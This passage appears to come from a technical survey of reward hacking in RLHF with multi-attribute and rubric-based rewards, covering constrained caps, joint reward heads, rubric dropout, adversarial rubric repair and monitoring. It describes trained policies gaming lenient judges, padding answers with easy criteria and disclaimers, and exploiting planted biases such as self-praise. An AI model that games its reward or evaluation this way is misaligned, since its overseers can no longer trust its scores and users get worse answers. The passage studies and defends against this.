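CARP also gives a policy a new attribute to exploit. A response could lower the reconstruction error by restating the question at length, or by staying on topic while getting the facts wrong. Lu and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility. They also found that the bonus works against safety, because a good refusal often matches a harmful prompt less closely than a dangerous answer. They switched it off for the 7% of training pairs where the chosen response matched the prompt much less closely than the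 rejected one, but CARP's safety score was still slightly lower than the ordinary model's.

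## Training a policy hard against attribute scores

The best-of-N tests of Crome, CARP and the compositional models of Go and colleagues applied only mild optimization pressure. Long reinforcement learning runs can push a policy much further, toward kinds of responses that never came up in those tests.

### Capping each component

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) were the first to study overoptimization in rewards with several components, in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. A higher score on each component means a better response only up to a point. Moskovitz and colleagues found that correlations between the components strongly affect where these points lie.

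Suppose, for example, that training on detail alone improves responses until the average detail score has risen by 2 standard deviations. If detail and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.5, helpfulness will have risen by about 1 standard deviation at that point. With a reward that weights both equally, helpfulness will have risen by 2 standard deviations when detail has risen by 2. The responses differ at the same detail score, so the score at which training stops improving them may differ too.

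To find the limits, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes the method, developers train policies without a KL penalty and plot an independent evaluation score against the reward. They then look for the policy closest to the starting model that reaches the limits without passing them:

minimize KL(π ‖ π₀) subject to E[cₖ(x, y)] = θₖ for each attribute k

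where θₖ is the limit for attribute k. The usual way to solve such a problem is to maximize

E[Σₖ μₖ · (cₖ(x, y) − θₖ)] − KL(π ‖ π₀)

The developer chooses a target for each attribute, and the Lagrange multipliers μₖ act as attribute weights that training adjusts. If the target for detail is 2 and the average score is 1.5, the weight on detail grows. If the average reaches 2.3, the weight shrinks and can become negative.

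Locating the limits this way requires a trustworthy measure of quality, even in a second version of the method that searches for them during a single training run. A cap restricts how high an attribute's average score can go, but not how the policy raises it.

### Preference and attribute heads trained together

*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025; not the SARM team) uses attribute ratings to make a single-score reward harder to exploit. Its model, SMORM, has one head for overall preference and others for attributes, all using the same hidden state. Training minimizes the sum of the Bradley-Terry loss on preferences and the squared error on attribute ratings. The two losses can use different datasets, and both update the shared network. After training, a developer can use the preference head alone, the mean of the attribute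 heads, or the average of the two. With the HelpSteer2 attributes, the mean gives verbosity a positive weight, whereas NVIDIA's search gave it a negative one.

The paper has two main theorems. The first says that a high preference score guarantees a certain average attribute score:

(1/K) · Σₖ cₖ(x, y) ≥ c · r(x, y) − ε

where r is the preference score, K is the number of attributes, and c and ε are constants. It assumes that the hidden states are bounded and that preferences and attribute ratings broadly agree. The guarantee is weak unless ε is small. Suppose c = 0.5 and ε = 1. A response with a preference score of 4 must have an average attribute score of at least 1, and one with a preference score of 2 must have at least 0. The second response could still have the higher attribute average. The theorem also concerns predicted attribute scores, so it doesn't protect against errors in the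 heads.

The second theorem is that, with enough data, joint training gives both kinds of head a lower expected error than separate training. Intuitively, both datasets help to estimate the same network. If preferences alone would estimate some parameter with a variance of 0.04 and ratings alone with 0.06, using both gives a variance of 1/(1/0.04 + 1/0.06) = 0.024. But this assumes that one ideal network suits both tasks. If raters' correctness scores partly reflect tone, training on them also makes the shared network more sensitive to tone.

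Zhang and colleagues trained small reward models on one set of preferences, optimized a policy against them on prompts from another source, and scored the results with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. With ODIN's reward, these scores rose modestly under best-of-N but fell during reinforcement learning. With SMORM's reward, they rose steadily under both methods, and the preference head alone did about as well as the average of all the heads. When the trained reward models were built on a 7-billion-parameter network instead of a 2-billion-parameter one, even the ordinary reward model showed no clear hacking on these prompts, so there was less hacking for SMORM to prevent.

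Joint training also raised the attribute heads' RewardBench score, from 66.0 to 79.9 in one comparison. This doesn't show that the heads measure their attributes better, because RewardBench tests overall preference, and leakage from the preference data into the attribute scores would also raise the score. Nobody collected new attribute ratings on the trained policies' responses.

### A training judge and a panel

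Rubric rewards allow a more direct test, because researchers can have stronger judges recheck every criterion on the trained policy's responses. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) does this for medical and science questions. Each prompt has its own list of criteria, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X," rather than fixed attributes like correctness.

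A language model judge marks each criterion as met (gₖ = 1) or not met (gₖ = 0). Desirable criteria have positive weights and undesirable ones have negative weights. The reward is

r(x, y) = [Σ wₖ · gₖ (desirable) + Σ |wₖ| · (1 − gₖ) (undesirable)] / Σ |wₖ|

so it lies between 0 and 1. In this invented example, a user describes a fever, a severe headache and a stiff neck. The response names two possible causes and suggests seeing a doctor if things get worse.

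| Criterion | Weight | Careful judge | Lenient judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tells the user to seek emergency care | 5 | Not met | Met |
| Names two possible causes | 3 | Met | Met |
| Recommends leftover antibiotics | −2 | Not met | Not met |
| **Reward** | | **0.5** | **1.0** |

The lenient judge counts advice to see a doctor as advice to seek emergency care, so a policy trained with this judge gets no extra reward for mentioning emergency care.

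Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, once for each combination of two subjects, medicine and science, and two judges. They checked the results with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which was used in training. Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on about 92% of the criteria in each subject.

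Their main measure is the exploitation rate. It looks only at criteria that the training judge newly credits, meaning that it accepts them now but rejected them 25 training steps earlier:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

If the training judge newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the first, the rate is 50%.

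| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, the training reward kept climbing while the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts leveled off. By the end, 65% of the criteria that the policy was newly credited with meeting were credited wrongly. This rate leaves out criteria the policy already met, so it isn't the share of the total reward that was false. The rate can rise just because real improvements become rarer, but the number of wrong credits also grew. Policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters showed the same climb of about 25 points in medicine.

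Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical conversations. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.316.

The panel also makes mistakes, so some of the 15–28% may be its errors. Against labels from medical and science experts, its members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on a measure that balances accuracy on met and unmet criteria. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored about 80, so it was as accurate as the panel on this test. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

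### How the judges went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds:

- Partial satisfaction (36.0%): the criterion has several parts, and the judge accepts a response that meets only some of them.
- Unstated content (34.6%): the judge credits a claim or explanation that the response only implies.
- Imprecise matching (29.4%): the judge accepts a related idea, or anything on the right topic, in place of the specific point.

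The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed over training. The policies got more credit from weaknesses that the judges had from the start. This suggests that developers could find many weaknesses before training by checking the judge on ordinary responses. Splitting criteria into single requirements should help with the first kind of error.

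### What better judging doesn't fix

A perfect judge can only check what the rubric mentions. To look for damage elsewhere, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge with the model it started from. When the panel judged with the rubric, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the starting model on 78.4%. They also rated both on a scale from 1 to 7:

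| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight is on things a response should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and only 8.6% is on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of content criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which are easy to add, rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

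However, the judges without a rubric were not neutral, because their instructions told them to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness also counts errors, so a response three times as long gets a lower score even if the same share of its claims is wrong. As responses met more of the content criteria, they contained more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. A reader who wants a thorough answer might mind the result less than these judges did.

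On HealthBench prompts, the same policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues note that HealthBench's rubrics put more weight on avoiding problems, 22.5% compared with 8.6%. That can't explain the smaller decline, because the policy never trained on those rubrics and the judges didn't see them. They suggest retraining with more weight on the penalties, which would test the effect of the weighting directly. They trained each policy only once.

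### Easy criteria that outweigh hard ones

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal and gives another reason for it. In a weighted sum, a response can miss the most important criterion and earn the points back on easier ones. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained on medical rubrics raised its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physician-agreed criteria about getting the main decision right for the user.

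The incentive exists before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recalculated the reward. Naming an extra medical item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9. If these effects are additive, making both changes would raise the reward by about 6 points.

They then grouped the criteria so that a response earned a group's weight only if it met every criterion in the group. Under a sum, meeting a criterion always earns that criterion's weight. In a group of two, meeting one criterion earns both weights if the response also meets the other, and nothing otherwise. If the policy meets the harder criterion 20% of the time, meeting the easier one earns on average only 40% of what it would under a sum with equal weights. Grouping recovered about a third of the lost points without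 changing the wording of the criteria. Cutting the answers' length by 42% recovered almost none, so verbosity alone doesn't explain the decline.

The full method also gives each group a condition that cancels its reward, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The method adds the groups' rewards together, so a policy can still offset a lower reward in one group with a higher reward in another.

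These results also show that comparisons made without a rubric depend on the choice of judge. On medical answers, two judges both preferred the untrained model, but on science answers, one preferred it 1.2% of the time and the other 90.3%. Mahmoud and colleagues used three judges that agreed, which is better evidence than the preference of one.

### Adding a known bias to the judge

In ordinary training, researchers don't know every bias a judge has or when the policy starts to exploit it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created biases deliberately. Their reward is

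r(x, y) = clean judge's score + 0.5 · b(y)

where b(y) is 1 if the response has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a blessing, praise for the response itself and a set format. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each one on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medicine.

The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. Wang and colleagues define the start of exploitation as the first step where the gap between the full reward and the clean score is large and the feature is common among high-scoring responses.

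| Dataset | Bias | Onset (training step) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | Blessing | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Set format | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 |

Policies exploited a bias sooner when its feature already tended to appear in good responses early in training. Six runs are too few to establish this as a rule, but it makes sense, because rewarding good responses would also make the feature more common. If the pattern holds, it is worrying for attribute scores, because a policy would first exploit the errors that most resemble the attribute. On HealthBench, training with the bonus for self-praise lowered the policy's score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without an added bias raised it to 47.4.

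They also built an AI agent that searches training logs to find when hacking began. It is given the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate clean and bias scores. Its best version was off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs, compared with 33 to 70 for versions of Claude Code, a general coding agent. Two simpler monitors that process responses one step at a time missed three of the six cases, and giving them the scores didn't help. The agent compares early and late responses, so it can find when a problem began in a finished run but may not catch one as it begins. All six runs contained hacking, so they don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

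### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is meant to stop a policy from relying on any one criterion. It removes a random part of each rubric at every training step and calculates the reward from the rest. All 16 responses to a prompt get the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable.

A response's advantage is the amount by which it beats the average response to the same prompt, and it is the sum of its leads on the individual criteria. If each criterion has a probability f of being left out, the advantage has

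mean (1 − f) · Σₖ dₖ and variance f · (1 − f) · Σₖ dₖ²

where dₖ is the weighted lead on criterion k. Suppose one response leads by 4 on a single criterion and another leads by 1 on each of four. With f = 0.5, both have an average advantage of 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The policy gets a noisier signal for a trick that satisfies one criterion than for broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

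They trained with GPT-4o-mini and checked the policies on new prompts with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. This table gives the stronger judge's average scores between steps 400 and 600:

| Subject and policy size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
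| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout barely changed the peak scores, so its main effect was to slow the later decline. The gains are fairly convincing in science but may be mostly noise in medicine. When Yang and colleagues ran the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout a second time, it scored 23.1, no better than without dropout.

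Overlapping criteria weaken the method. If three criteria repeat one requirement, dropping each criterion independently with probability 0.5 removes all three only 12.5% of the time (0.5³). Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, which removes the requirement about half the time. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in the reported comparisons. The 2.8-point gain is over the run that scored 23.1. The first run scored 26.2, slightly higher than both Block Dropout runs.

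The 8-billion-parameter medical policy did worse with an alternative that gives extra weight to criteria on which the sampled responses differ (27.0) than with ordinary training (28.2). Dropping 60% of the criteria also hurt slightly, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained.

Dropout mainly addresses the first failure that Mahmoud and colleagues describe, in which a policy exploits the judge's mistakes. In science, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and the stronger judge rejected fell from 37.3% to 29.5% for the largest policy. Dropout can't add a penalty for something that no criterion mentions.

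### Attacking a rubric before training

RubricArmor works on the second failure, by looking for omissions and vague criteria before training starts. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, a different team from the one behind Rubric Dropout, repeat two steps:

1. An attacker writes a bad response that satisfies every criterion. A separate judge has to confirm that the defect is real and serious.
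2. A repair agent revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer agrees that the valid criteria are still intact.

In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, and the revised one also checks the location. The revision process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

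Yang and colleagues tested how often the rubrics gave the better of two responses a higher score on nine sets of comparisons. RubricArmor averaged 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 70.1% for rubrics that a language model wrote in one attempt. The average fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing responses that had them, so the concrete responses contributed a lot. In one test, the rubrics grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on average, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

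They then trained three policies on 2,000 prompts, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubrics, though many of the leads were small. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, its AlpacaEval win rate was slightly lower than the best earlier method's before adjusting for length (39.6% against 40.0%) but higher after (33.6% against 31.9%). Yang and colleagues call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking. They don't report how a stronger judge's score changed during training, which would be more direct evidence.

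The same language model serves as the attacker, the quality judge, the repair agent and the reviewer, so any error it can't recognize will survive every round. A policy also gets far more than seven attempts. The method should remove obvious omissions, but it can't show that no omissions remain.

### Watching each attribute during training

A reward with named parts might let a developer notice hacking in one part before it affects the total. None of these studies measured whether this happens, but some of their results are relevant.

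The training judge's scores alone are a poor guide to policy quality. After 600 steps, the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 89.5% of the science criteria for Yang and colleagues' ordinary 8-billion-parameter policy and 88.3% for the one trained with 50% dropout. The stronger judge accepted 46.0% and 53.4%, respectively. Plotting the training judge's verdicts separately for each criterion would mostly add curves that rise for reasons other than better responses.

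The attribute curves become useful when a second judge scores the same attributes, because a growing gap between the two judges' scores shows which attribute has the problem. They may also give an earlier warning than the total score, depending on how the inflation is spread. Suppose the reward is the average of five attributes, and the measurement errors in their gaps are independent and equal in size. If all the inflation is in one attribute, that attribute's gap stands out from the noise √5, or about 2.2, times as clearly as the gap in the total. If the inflation is equal across all five, the total is the clearer signal by the same factor. More curves also mean more false alarms. With 30 attributes and an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on each, at least one will go off at about 26% of checkpoints.

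The best warning signal in these studies doesn't use separate scores at all. Mahmoud and colleagues show the policy the rubric, sample its responses, and then measure how likely the policy would be to write the same responses without seeing it:

Δ = average of (log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, rubric)), per token

This number, the self-internalization gap, is usually negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to answer as if it had the rubric. Its correlation with the panel's reward over training was between 0.91 and 0.97. In all four runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward, whereas the training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of training. A developer has to train somewhat past the peak to recognize it, but can then go back to the version of the policy from the peak. The measure treats answers written with the rubric as the ideal, so it can't detect qualities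 that the rubric leaves out.

### From per-prompt criteria to fixed attributes

The exploitation rates in these experiments don't predict how often a policy would exploit an attribute head. The rubrics list different criteria for each prompt, often about 30, while ArmoRM and NVIDIA's models score the same attributes for every prompt. An attribute head also makes different mistakes from a judge that reads a written criterion.

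Weighted sums are still a problem with a fixed list of attributes, because high scores for coherence and detail can make up for a low score for correctness, just as easy medical criteria made up for missing advice. A developer could require a minimum correctness score before other attributes count, but this works only if the correctness score is accurate. A fixed list can also omit important attributes. If it has none for calibrated confidence, the bias substitution that Lamparth and colleagues describe could go unnoticed.

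Fixed attributes may even be easier to exploit than prompt-specific rubrics in some ways. In their work on dropout, Yang and colleagues point out that when a generic criterion such as "well-organized" appears in many rubrics, one trick earns a reward on all those prompts. A fixed attribute applies to every prompt. It also provides less to check a response against, because a medical rubric can state the right treatment, while a correctness head must have learned it in training.

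Dropout would be easy to try on a fixed list of attributes, but helpfulness and correctness overlap so much in HelpSteer2 that they would probably have to be dropped together. RubricArmor's repairs would be harder to copy because adding an attribute to a trained reward model requires new labels and a new head.

A fixed list makes monitoring simpler because every response is scored on every attribute. A developer could train a policy against NVIDIA's heads, have people rate 400 of its responses at each of several checkpoints, and compare their average ratings with the heads' average scores. If the difference between a head and a rater has a standard deviation of 1 point, the average gap at each checkpoint would have a standard error of 0.05, so an inflation of 0.2 points in the correctness score would be easy to see.
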